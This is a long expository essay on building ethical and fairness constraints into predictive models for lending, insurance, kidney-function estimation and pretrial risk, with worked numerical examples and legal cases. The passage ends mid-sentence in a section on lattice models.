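# Ethical constraints built into predictive models: how they work, what they guarantee and whose values they express

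## Predictive models and the places a constraint can enter

A predictive model is a function that uses facts about a new case to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, insurers to set premiums, and hospitals to decide which patients to see first. An analyst fits the function to past cases, ordinarily aiming only for accuracy. An ethical constraint is a further condition that the analyst builds into the model or into the decisions based on it. It might require that the model ignore an applicant's age, or that two groups of applicants be approved for loans at similar rates. Most research on these constraints is called algorithmic fairness, although some of the constraints have more to do with merit or need.

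Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay). It knows five things about each applicant: income, number of missed payments, length of credit history, age and postcode.

### From old loans to a decision

The lender starts from its file of old loans, which records the same five facts about each borrower and the target, which is whether the borrower defaulted. The analyst chooses a family of candidate functions, for instance weighted sums of the five inputs, and a loss, which measures how wrong an estimate was. A common loss is the squared error. If the model estimated a borrower's chance of default at 0.2 and the borrower defaulted (recorded as 1), the loss is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If the borrower repaid (recorded as 0), the loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Training searches the family for the function f with the lowest average loss, L(f), on the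 old loans.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification* that the ideal predictor under squared loss is a kind of lookup table that gives, for each combination of facts, the share of such borrowers who defaulted. No lender has enough records to fill in that table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Many exact combinations of income, age and postcode appear once or never, so the fitted function estimates their default rates using whatever shape happened to fit the neighbouring cases.

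A low average loss can also hide poor predictions for a small group. Kearns and Roth, in *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), point out that a small group contributes little to the average, so when one function cannot fit two groups well, training favours the larger one. This happens without any ill will from the analyst.

The model gives each applicant a score, here an estimated chance of default. The lender then needs a rule for turning scores into decisions, usually a cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write this rule as d(x) = 1, meaning refusal, whenever the score s(x) reaches a threshold t. The right threshold depends on how much mistakes cost. If a default loses the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns, lending to someone with default chance p earns (1 − p) − 9p on average, which is positive only when p is below 10%.

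### Constraint, penalty or later correction

A lender that wants more than accuracy from its model can change the old records before training, for example by giving some past cases more weight than others. It can also change the training itself or adjust the results afterwards.

Constrained training keeps the search for low loss but shrinks the set of functions the lender will accept:

minimise L(f) subject to g(f) ≤ 0.

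Here g(f) measures how far the function breaks the rule, and a value of zero or less means it complies. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for a range of fairness rules. Suppose the lender decides that approval rates for applicants under 30 and applicants aged 30 or over may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Then g(f) is the gap minus 5, and any function with a gap above 5 points is excluded.

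With a penalty, the analyst instead minimises L(f) + λg(f), where λ is a fixed weight that sets how much a point of the gap counts against an error. The two recipes look like near relations, but they can pick different models. Say the lender has three candidates, and measures loss as wrong predictions per 100 applicants:

| Model | L(f): errors per 100 | Approval gap, in points | g(f) | L + λg at λ = 0.1 | L + λg at λ = 0.2 |
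|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 15 | 10 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| B | 11.6 | 5 | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| C | 12.0 | 0 | −5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

Constrained training picks B, the more accurate of the two models that comply. A penalty with λ = 0.1 picks A, whose gap is three times the permitted one. A penalty with λ = 0.2 picks C, which is less accurate than B and more equal than the lender asked for. No value of λ picks B, because A has a lower total than B when λ is below 0.16, and C has a lower total than B when λ is above 0.08.

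If the lender buys better data and A's errors fall to 8.5 while B and C stay the same, A's total at λ = 0.2 drops to 10.5. A then wins despite breaking the rule, because its accuracy outweighs the penalty even though the weight hasn't changed. The constraint would exclude A even if it made no errors. The lender could instead penalize only the part of the gap above 5 points, which would make it possible for B to be chosen, but the improved A would still beat B, with a total of 10.5 against 11.6.

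Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same failure for the smooth problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x is between 0 and π/2 and ε is between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. A fixed weight below 1 gives π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 gives 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary. When the loss and the rule are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a correct weight does exist, but the analyst has to find it, and neural networks are rarely convex. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that raises the weight while the model breaks the rule, and lowers it when the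 model satisfies the rule with room to spare, hit the target at 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability probably matters more to a lender than the geometry does. If a lender relaxes its limit from 5 points to 8, the change in policy is visible, whereas lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning. A penalty is still the better tool, as they accept, for something the lender merely prefers, such as a simpler model, where no particular threshold is meaningful.

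Writing a constraint down is also easier than training a model to satisfy it. An approval rate jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cut-off, but the usual training methods need quantities that change smoothly. Kliachkin and colleagues therefore limit the difference in average loss between groups, which is a smoother but different quantity. They also report that no existing algorithm comes with guarantees for neural networks under constraints of this general kind. So the rule the lender announces may not be quite the one its software follows.

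Correction after training changes how the lender uses the model's scores, not the model itself. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Hardt, Price and Srebro showed in 2016 that a decision-maker can equalise error rates across groups by adjusting a fixed score, with some randomness. In practice, each group gets a separate cut-off. Under-30s might get a loan if their estimated chance of default is below 12%, and everyone else if theirs is below 10%. The randomness can decide the outcome for an applicant near the cut-off. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that a widely used correction tool gave different outputs on otherwise identical runs until he fixed its random seed.

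Correcting a model's predictions after training is practical for a lender that buys its scores from a vendor, because it often cannot retrain the model but can always move its own cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations and found that correcting the most accurate model after training matched or beat every other method they could evaluate, at every balance between accuracy and equal error rates. Narla tested one correction tool on data from lending, criminal justice, health care and other fields. Where groups started more than 20 percentage points apart in their rate of positive predictions, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. Where they started less than 5 points apart, it made things worse in 3 of 4. Four cases is little evidence, but the two studies' results are compatible, because Cruz and Hardt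 compared ways of closing a gap and Narla's near-equal cases had hardly any gap to close. Separate cut-offs also require the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to and act on it, so a lender that has committed not to use age cannot correct by age.

### Four kinds of restriction

The rule discussed so far limits an approval gap. Lenders can restrict other things, and their choice changes what an applicant can hold them to.

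A ban on an input constrains the lender's procedure by limiting what information it may consult. Corbett-Davies and Goel write this as d(x) = d(x′), where d is the decision, for any two applicants x and x′ who match on every unprotected input. Two people with the same income, missed payments, credit history and postcode must therefore get the same decision even if their ages differ. An auditor can check most of this from the list of inputs, without data on loan outcomes. The ban may still achieve little, because postcode and credit history carry information about age.

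A rule about direction governs how a model treats one person. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) defines it as f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every positive δ, where z is one input and x is all the others. For the lender, one more missed payment must never lower the estimated chance of default while the other four facts stay the same. When Wang and Gupta trained a model without the rule on records of Taiwanese credit card users, it predicted a lower default rate for people five or six months behind on their bills than for people two or three months behind. Few borrowers in the data were that late, and the model had fitted the noise in their records.

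The lender may also accept a factor and the direction of its effect, but cap the size of that effect. It could require that a change of postcode alone move the estimated chance of default by no more than 2 percentage points, or |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 0.02 for applicants who differ only in postcode. A cap of zero would ban any effect from the factor. The cap again protects the individual applicant, through comparison with someone similar. Dwork and colleagues proposed a general version in 2012. *Fairness*, a set of course slides from Data Responsibly, summarises it as minimising expected loss subject to a Lipschitz condition, under which the difference in how two people fare may not exceed the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity.

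Limits on results across groups apply to a statistic of many people, such as the approval gap or a gap in error rates, so nobody can tell from a single refused application whether the lender complied. Wang and Gupta give the example of a national agency that must fund poorer schools at least as often as richer ones on average. The agency can meet that target while richer schools still do better in some states. A model can also favour the poorer of any two otherwise identical schools and still miss the national target, because poorer and richer schools differ in other ways that affect the decision.

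### Duties, consequences and exact rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as whether an act is right, depend only on consequences. Deontological theories judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. According to the encyclopedia's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the familiar versions hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects, and that each person must obey the norm rather than maximise how often people in general obey it.

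Wang and Gupta call their direction rules deontological because they govern how a model may respond to any individual's facts, and they call group statistics consequentialist because those measure aggregate outcomes. The labels are useful, but they conflate what a restriction is about with how firmly the lender holds to it. A limit on the approval gap concerns aggregate outcomes, yet a lender that imposes it as a constraint will give up any amount of accuracy to keep it, which is a deontological attitude. A lender that writes "never favour a missed payment" as a penalty will break the rule if doing so improves accuracy enough.

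*Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) describes constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good. Some deontologists treat these constraints as absolute, and others allow exceptions, especially to avert catastrophe. A mathematical constraint is absolute in the same sense. *Bounded Morality* (2026), for example, gives any option that breaks a rule a value of minus infinity, so no benefit can make up for it. A penalty is more like a constraint that allows exceptions, but its weight, λ, determines how much benefit is enough to override it, and that may be far less than averting a catastrophe.

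Moral norms can stay vague in ordinary life because people and courts settle the hard cases as they arise. Kearns and Roth stress that norms used in training must be made precise. The search needs a number g(f) for every candidate function f, and nobody can expect a trained model to have a property that the analyst did not explicitly ask for. "Treat applicants fairly whatever their age" does not define such a number. The lender might mean that age must not enter the score, that being older must never count against anyone, that age may shift the estimate by at most 2 points, or that similar proportions of young and old applicants should get loans. These requirements lead to different models, so someone has to choose one before training starts.

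Even "similar results across groups" can be defined exactly in several ways. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) discusses three standard definitions and notes that no algorithm satisfies them all. The conflict arises, with some narrow exceptions, when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rejected applicant sues a company for discrimination, and the company tells the judge that it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. Even if the proof is correct for one definition, the algorithm would still fail at least one of the other two.

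## Forbidding the use of an input

A lender that promises not to use applicants' ages could mean several things. The most literal meaning is that age does not appear in the formula that produces the score. A stricter promise is that no other input serves as a proxy for age, so a short credit history counts only for what it reveals about default, not for what it reveals about the applicant's age. The lender could also promise that age does not affect the score even indirectly, which is hard because no 22-year-old can have a 20-year credit history. A lender can keep one of these promises while breaking another, so its critics and defenders may both be right about whether the same model uses age.

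### How a dropped input comes back

Take a simplified version of the lender's problem, in which the true chance of default is

risk = 0.10 + 0.20x + 0.10g.

Here x is 1 for applicants with a short credit history and 0 for everyone else, and g is 1 for applicants under 30 and 0 for older ones. Half of all applicants are under 30, and 60% of them have a short history, compared with 20% of older applicants.

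If the analyst drops g and refits the model, it predicts the average default rate for each value of x. Of every 80 applicants with a short history, 60 are under 30, so the group's average is 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.375. Of every 120 with a longer history, 40 are under 30, so the average is 0.10 + 0.10/3, or about 0.133. The weight on x rises from 0.20 to about 0.242 because applicants with short histories are more likely to be under 30. A 50-year-old with a short history has a true risk of 0.30 but gets a score of 0.375, because the model now gives everyone with a short history the same score.

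Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to stop this. The analyst first fits the model with g included, which gives x its proper weight of 0.20, and then replaces g with its average, 0.5, for every applicant. The formula becomes 0.15 + 0.20x, so the lender no longer needs to ask anyone's age.

| Method | Score if x = 0 | Score if x = 1 | Weight on x | Gap between group means | Mean squared distance from true risk |
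|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use g | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.30 or 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Drop g and refit | 0.133 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.097 | 0.0021 |
| Fit with g, then average it out | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| Drop both g and x | 0.23 | 0.23 | none | 0 | 0.0161 |

Averaging is slightly less accurate than dropping g. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) explain in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* that this is because a model refitted without g still contains some information about it. They expect a company to drop g if the law forbids only its direct use, because doing so sorts risks better. But Pope and Sydnor emphasise that averaging loses far less accuracy than banning every suspicious input.

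The two methods, dropping the protected trait g and averaging over it, differ in a single term. If μ(x, g) is the best estimate that uses everything, dropping g produces the sum over groups of μ(x, g) × P(g | x), where P(g | x) is the chance that someone with inputs x belongs to group g. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes this as implicitly inferring the protected trait. Averaging replaces P(g | x) with weights P\*(g) that are the same for everybody. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) compares the two kinds of price in an experiment. The premium that left gender out remained discriminatory because smoking status carried information about gender.

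The better the permitted inputs predict the banned one, the more of its effect returns. Compared with averaging, using g openly widens the gap between group means by 0.10, and dropping g widens it by about 0.017, so roughly 17% of the effect returns. When the trait adds a fixed amount to risk, as here, that percentage equals the share of the variation in g that the permitted inputs explain. With one permitted input, it is the square of that input's correlation with g, and the correlation in this example is 0.41. In a simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues that raised the correlation from 0 to 0.86, about 30% of the effect returned at a correlation of 0.6.

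A model with hundreds of inputs could restore nearly all of a banned input's effect even if no single remaining input tracks the protected trait closely, because the effect depends on how well the inputs predict the trait together. An auditor therefore can't just remove suspicious inputs one by one. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental problem as data sets grow and AI improves. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use as something that happens inside a model and gives algorithms to detect and remove it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, detect proxies in linear models by looking for parts of the model's behaviour that correlate closely with the protected trait.

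Averaging still leaves a gap of 0.08, entirely because more young applicants have short histories. The gap would exist even if age had no effect of its own on default. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) illustrates this with a model in which the protected trait adds no information about claims. The price in that model is free of proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups.

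Pope and Sydnor tried their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which US states use to manage unemployment benefits. Black, Smith and colleagues, who studied the programme in Kentucky, explain that a model predicts how long each claimant will stay unemployed, or how likely the claimant is to use up the benefits. Claimants with high predictions must attend employment and training services early on or lose their payments. A proxy effect could force more people from one group into these services, which some might welcome as help and others might resent as a condition of payment. Pope and Sydnor report that their method can eliminate proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning the contentious inputs. According to Aseervatham and colleagues, Pope and Sydnor also confirm, in theory and in data, that simply omitting the inputs gives more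 accurate predictions than averaging.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

Somebody has to choose which inputs to ban, and one approach is to ask the public. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) does this for predictions of criminal risk. It treats the choice of inputs as a matter of procedural fairness, meaning the fairness of how a decision-maker reaches a decision rather than of who gets what.

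Aseervatham and colleagues cite a 2014 survey on insurance pricing by Schmeiser, Stoermer and Wagner in the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland. Respondents generally accepted that insurers charge different people different premiums, but found gender and age the least acceptable reasons, especially when they saw how large the existing price gaps were. A panel that votes on a list of inputs without seeing the prices might therefore approve some that it would reject after seeing them.

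Following such judgements can make predictions less accurate if people reject every input correlated with a protected trait. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) cites 1987 work by Petersilia and Turner, who found that leaving out factors correlated with race cut the accuracy of predictions of reoffending by 5 to 12 percentage points. Yang and Dobbie's own data come from New York City's pretrial system, where courts decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Every commonly used input there was highly correlated with race, so a ban on correlated inputs would exclude them all.

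People can also object to an input for reasons unrelated to proxies. Someone may think it wrong to hold a father's convictions against his son, whatever their race, and would still object if the convictions were less correlated with race. Pope and Sydnor's procedure still applies, because the analyst can average out any input, whether or not the law protects it.

### Removing causal influence

Neither dropping age nor averaging it out removes its causal influence. Being 22 causes a short credit history, and the short history raises the score. Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard that does deal with such routes in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction meets it if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. In the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the condition is in essence

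P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | x, a).

Ŷ is the prediction, a is the person's actual group and a′ is another group. U stands for background facts about the person that neither the protected trait nor the other inputs cause. With an ordinary ban on using age, the comparison is between applicants whose other entries match. Here, the other entries also change wherever a different age would have changed them.

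To meet the standard, the analyst writes down a causal model, uses it to estimate the background facts, and predicts from those. Suppose the length of an applicant's credit history equals the typical length for her age plus a personal offset. A 25-year-old with six years of history, where five is typical, has an offset of one year. If she were 50, and 25 years were typical, she would have 26 years of history and the same offset. A score that uses the offset instead of the raw length would treat her the same at either age. But the lender needs her age to calculate the offset, so the formula has to use age to remove its influence.

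The calculation depends on the causal model being right. Perhaps her history is 20% longer than typical, not one year longer, in which case she would have 30 years of it at 50, and her score should reflect that ratio. The two assumptions can rank the same applicants differently, and past loans can't settle which is right because no record shows the same person at two ages on the same day. A comparison across race or sex is even further from anything a lender could observe. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) counts this reliance on assumptions in the approach's favor, because a causal model forces the analyst to state assumptions that other definitions leave implicit. That seems right, although stating an assumption doesn't provide a way to test it.

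Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, the rule that scores or decisions be distributed alike across groups. If the background facts have the same distribution in both groups, a score that depends only on those facts must have the same distribution too. One paper concluded that the two standards are basically the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion, and a small example shows that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose half of each group has some background trait. The lender gives a score of 0.2 to young people with the trait and old people without it, and 0.4 to everyone else. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, but every applicant would get a different score if they were in the other group with the same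 trait.

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more practical objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). Using college admissions as their example, they show that enforcing various causal definitions of fairness can produce a student body that is both less academically prepared and less diverse than the college could otherwise have.

An example shows how that can happen. A college has 50 places and 100 applicants, 20 of them from a minority. Twelve of the minority applicants are well prepared, as are 56 of the other 80. Suppose ancestry has influenced everything on the application forms, and the college can't work out what each record would otherwise have looked like. A lottery is then the obvious way to comply. On average, it admits 10 minority students, and 34 of the 50 students admitted are well prepared. If the college instead admits the 12 well-prepared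 minority applicants and 38 of the other well-prepared applicants, it gets more minority students and every student is well prepared.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have the college include its preference for diversity in the quantity it maximises than restrict which policies it may consider. In the previous section's terms, this is closer to a penalty than to a constraint. Someone who holds that ancestry must never influence admission could answer that the rule was not supposed to maximise anything, and that keeping a duty often leaves some people worse off. This reply is coherent, but it is harder to defend if those people include the ones the duty was meant to protect, as Nilforoshan and colleagues warn they may. Kusner and colleagues originally made a different argument, that criteria based only on statistical independence cannot address how unfairness arises. This gives a college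 a reason to build causal models even if it chooses not to be bound by them.

### Sex and the price of insurance

European law applied the most literal form of this ban to the whole insurance industry. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from letting sex affect individuals' premiums and benefits, but allowed member states to permit proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exemption for life insurance. On 1 March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

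The Council of the European Union had argued that men and women with different risks are not in comparable situations, so insurers may treat them differently. The Court didn't dispute the statistics, but reasoned that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. This directive aimed at unisex pricing, which presupposes that men and women are comparable, and an exemption with no end date worked against that aim. The argument is narrow, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) state that the ruling does not affect pricing by age or disability.

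The guidelines also let insurers keep recording customers' sex, using it to set reserves, and aiming advertising at men or women. Insurers may use factors correlated with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". Short credit history in the lender's example would pass that test, since it itself raises the risk by 0.20. The test does not settle whether a company may charge as if it raised the risk by 0.242. Aseervatham and colleagues note that the guidelines give no quantitative method, so an insurer could comply while letting proxies absorb part of the effect of sex.

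Aseervatham and colleagues estimated how much this would matter, using about 36,000 motor liability policies that one German insurer held in 2011, before the ban took effect. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. Women aged 41 to 45 paid about €8 more than comparable men, and women aged 71 to 75 about €37 more. The study then compared the prices produced by simply leaving sex out with those from Pope and Sydnor's method. The two were almost identical for middle-aged drivers but differed for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women. In the 21–25 group, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, so engine power could stand in for sex.

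A pricing formula without sex matched the insurer's actual premiums nearly as well as one with it (a correlation of 0.836 against 0.838), and the insurer could strengthen the proxy effect just by letting the price of engine power vary with age. These figures are evidence of how an insurer could reprice its existing policies. Because they are based on premiums and not accident claims, they are evidence of the effect on customers only if the old prices followed real risks.

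The effect on actual prices is less clear. One month after the change, the price-comparison site Uswitch (2013) looked at quotes for more than 20,000 British drivers. Women's average premiums had risen by 8% and men's had fallen by 6%, which narrowed the gap from 14% to 2%. Premiums for women aged 17 and 18 had risen by 50%. The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* (2017) later reported steep rises for men. Both findings are consistent with full compliance with the ban on using sex, because average premiums also depend on the cars people drive and how far they drive them. Newcastle University (2016) called the evidence of the ruling's impact in the UK limited. It also pointed out that the Court never told insurers to raise women's prices, since they could have complied by lowering men's.

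Some evidence suggests that unisex pricing can raise premiums overall. Aseervatham and colleagues cite studies by the consultancy Oxera, which found that unisex motor premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the weighted average of gender-based premiums. Oxera suggested that insurers might be charging for the cost of the change and for uncertainty about who would buy at the new prices.

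### Race and the estimate of kidney function

The American debate over kidney function concerned an equation that explicitly included race. Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly takes a lot of work, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly. The 2009 version of a widely used equation, CKD-EPI, used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes the race term to earlier studies that found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The equation therefore gave a Black patient a higher estimated GFR, indicating healthier kidneys, than a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with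 the same creatinine level.

Critics objected that race is a social category and that the term could misclassify kidney disease. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. After ten months' work it recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt a new equation without race, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts. The 2021 equation is

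GFR = 142 × min(c/κ, 1)^α × max(c/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female,

where c is creatinine, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gets an estimate of about 69, whatever his race. A woman of the same age with the same blood test gets about 52. So the reform removed one protected trait and left sex and age in place, with large effects.

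The crudest way to remove race from the equation was to delete the race term and leave the other numbers alone. According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, this leads to greater systematic underestimation of GFR among Black adults. Similarly, if the lender's analyst deletes g without refitting, every score becomes 0.10 + 0.20x, which is exactly right for older applicants and 0.10 too low for every applicant under 30.

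Refitting the equation without race spreads the error across both groups. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates GFR in non-Black people and underestimates it in Black people, and that the 2009 equation is more accurate for non-Black patients. The European laboratory federation has taken the crude option of keeping the 2009 equation and dropping the values for Black patients without refitting, citing their smaller share of Europe's population. By adopting the 2021 equation, American laboratories accepted somewhat worse estimates for most patients and avoided placing all of the error on Black patients.

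The choice changes whether large numbers of people are diagnosed. Under the 2021 equation, an estimated 26.9 million of 246.6 million people in the United States have chronic kidney disease, compared with 29.6 million under the 2009 equation. An analysis of 1.6 million Swedish adults found a similar decrease. Learning whether the people who lost or gained a diagnosis are better off would require follow-up of patients.

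Later work suggests that the dilemma came largely from the blood test. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gives estimates of GFR that do not depend on race. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that an equation combining it with creatinine agrees better with measured GFR and has a smaller bias between race groups, and *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, reaches the same conclusion. However, the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available. Race had been a substitute for a measurement that laboratories weren't making, and the better measurement removed most of the reason to use it. A lender in the same position might look for whatever makes younger borrowers default more often, such as unstable employment, and ask about that.

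### Using a protected trait on purpose

Sometimes ignoring a trait hurts the people the ban was supposed to help. Change the lender's example so that g marks recent immigrants, who often have short local credit histories but default less than other people with the same history:

risk = 0.20 + 0.20x − 0.10g.

The two groups are again equal in size, and 60% of immigrants have a short history, compared with 20% of other applicants. The true average risk is 0.22 for immigrants and 0.24 for everyone else. If the lender drops g and refits the model, immigrants' average score rises to about 0.26 and everyone else's falls to about 0.20. Averaging g out increases the error, giving scores of 0.27 and 0.19. Only a model that uses g ranks the groups correctly, because the other two methods discard the one fact that counted in immigrants' favour.

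A lender that wants to remove a trait's influence from its scores entirely still needs records of that trait to check whether it has succeeded. Nobody can discover that the weight on credit history has risen from 0.20 to 0.242 without knowing which applicants are young. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a consensus that blinding a model to race or sex does not prevent discriminatory effects, makes bias harder to detect and in some cases could make it worse. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that lawmakers require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, or to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted inputs.

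Yang and Dobbie tested two statistical corrections of that kind on the New York pretrial data. Both remove the direct and proxy effects of race, even when every input is correlated with race. Compared with commonly used algorithms, both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to letting race count in the score. Yang and Dobbie explain that courts read the Equal Protection Clause as a prohibition on racial classification, whether the classification harms or benefits a group. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race. A few scholars disagree, including J. C. Oleson, who argued in 2011 that public safety is a compelling enough interest to justify using race as one factor among many. He drew an analogy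 with *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the 2003 case that allowed a law school to consider race in admissions. That analogy is much weaker since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*.

The law on proxies is much less settled. Yang and Dobbie found no general precedent and argue that their corrections respect equal protection because the resulting scores do not treat anyone differently for belonging to a group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes that lawmakers gradually develop caps on how much proxy power a model may have. European insurers may have more freedom, because the Commission's guidelines allow them to use sex in aggregate calculations as long as individual prices do not differ by sex. This appears to permit fitting a model with sex and then averaging it out.

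The moral case against using the trait rests on respect for individuals. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, reads the Supreme Court's cases as holding that using race to predict what a person will think or do disrespects that person as an individual. On this view favourable predictions are objectionable too, so the immigrant with a short credit history has no claim to the lower score. A defender of prediction can answer that every score judges people by the record of others who resemble them, whether in race or in missed payments. Anyone who makes the objection must then explain why some resemblances are worse than others. The obvious explanation is the history of unjust treatment based on race, but that history is also the main reason people give for using race to repair the damage.

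Respect for individuals doesn't clearly favour leaving the trait out, either. The 50-year-old with a short credit history gets 0.375 from the model that drops age and 0.35 from the model that averages it out. The difference exists only because other people with short histories tend to be young. To remove it, the lender has to record its customers' ages and use them in training. Aseervatham and colleagues call this potentially counterproductive, since a company that holds the information can also misuse it.

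## Fixing the direction in which a factor may count

A lender that includes a factor such as missed payments in its model can still promise that more missed payments will never lower a borrower's estimated risk. Statisticians call the direction rule introduced earlier, f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z), a monotonicity constraint. For a smooth function, this means the slope ∂f/∂z is never negative. The inequality is reversed for inputs like income, which should never raise the estimated risk. Both conditions must hold for every combination x of the other inputs, including combinations that no past borrower had.

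The condition allows the two scores to be equal, so a model that ignores missed payments complies with it. A model that gives everybody the same score complies with every rule of this kind. A lender that wants missed payments to affect the score has to require the strict version, with > in place of ≥.

### Good attributes and bad luck

Wang and Gupta use these constraints to express the moral principles that a model should not penalise people for a good attribute, such as paying a bill early, and that it should favour the less fortunate when all else is equal. Their examples include fines that never fall as the offence gets worse, babysitters' pay that never falls as the hours rise, and the US policy of giving sicker patients a higher score for a transplant. An emergency room might likewise require that if two patients are otherwise identical, the one who has waited longer goes first.

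The data may support one of these principles and contradict the other. Paying on time does predict repayment, so a rule against penalising it mostly stops the model from fitting chance patterns. But if donors have always preferred richer schools, a model that favours poorer ones departs from a real pattern and predicts donors' choices less accurately. Wang and Gupta accept that an ethical constraint can reduce measured accuracy when the training and test data share a bias. They give the invented example of a model that predicts how highly reviewers will rate a résumé. It marks down the most experienced candidates because the reviewers discriminated by age. A rule that more experience can never lower the score would remove that penalty, but the model would match the reviewers' ratings somewhat less closely.

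### How a model gets the direction wrong

A model can break such a rule even without bias in the records. Wang and Gupta trained several models on the records of 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, using only undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. At an LSAT score of 15, on the scale in the data, a neural network rated a student with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than one with 3.5. At a grade average of 2.5, it rated a student with an LSAT score of 10 more likely to pass than one with 15. A model built from decision trees also rated some students less likely to pass because their results were better.

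Although there were nineteen thousand records and only two inputs, few students had such low scores, and the models fitted the noise in those few records. The reversal in the Taiwanese credit card data had the same cause, as only 122 of the training records showed a payment three or more months late.

A reversal can also occur when data are clean and plentiful. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7. Because that group would include the university's best students, people with a 2.7 could be more successful on average than people with slightly higher grades from elsewhere. A model could predict these averages correctly and still penalise a student at another university for raising her grades slightly above 2.7.

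### A model made of four numbers

To see how an analyst can rule out every such reversal in advance, it helps to start with a very small model. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, use a lattice, which is a grid of stored scores with a rule for filling in the space between them. With two inputs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the smallest lattice has four corners. The stored score θ10 applies where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and the other three follow the same pattern. In between, the score is

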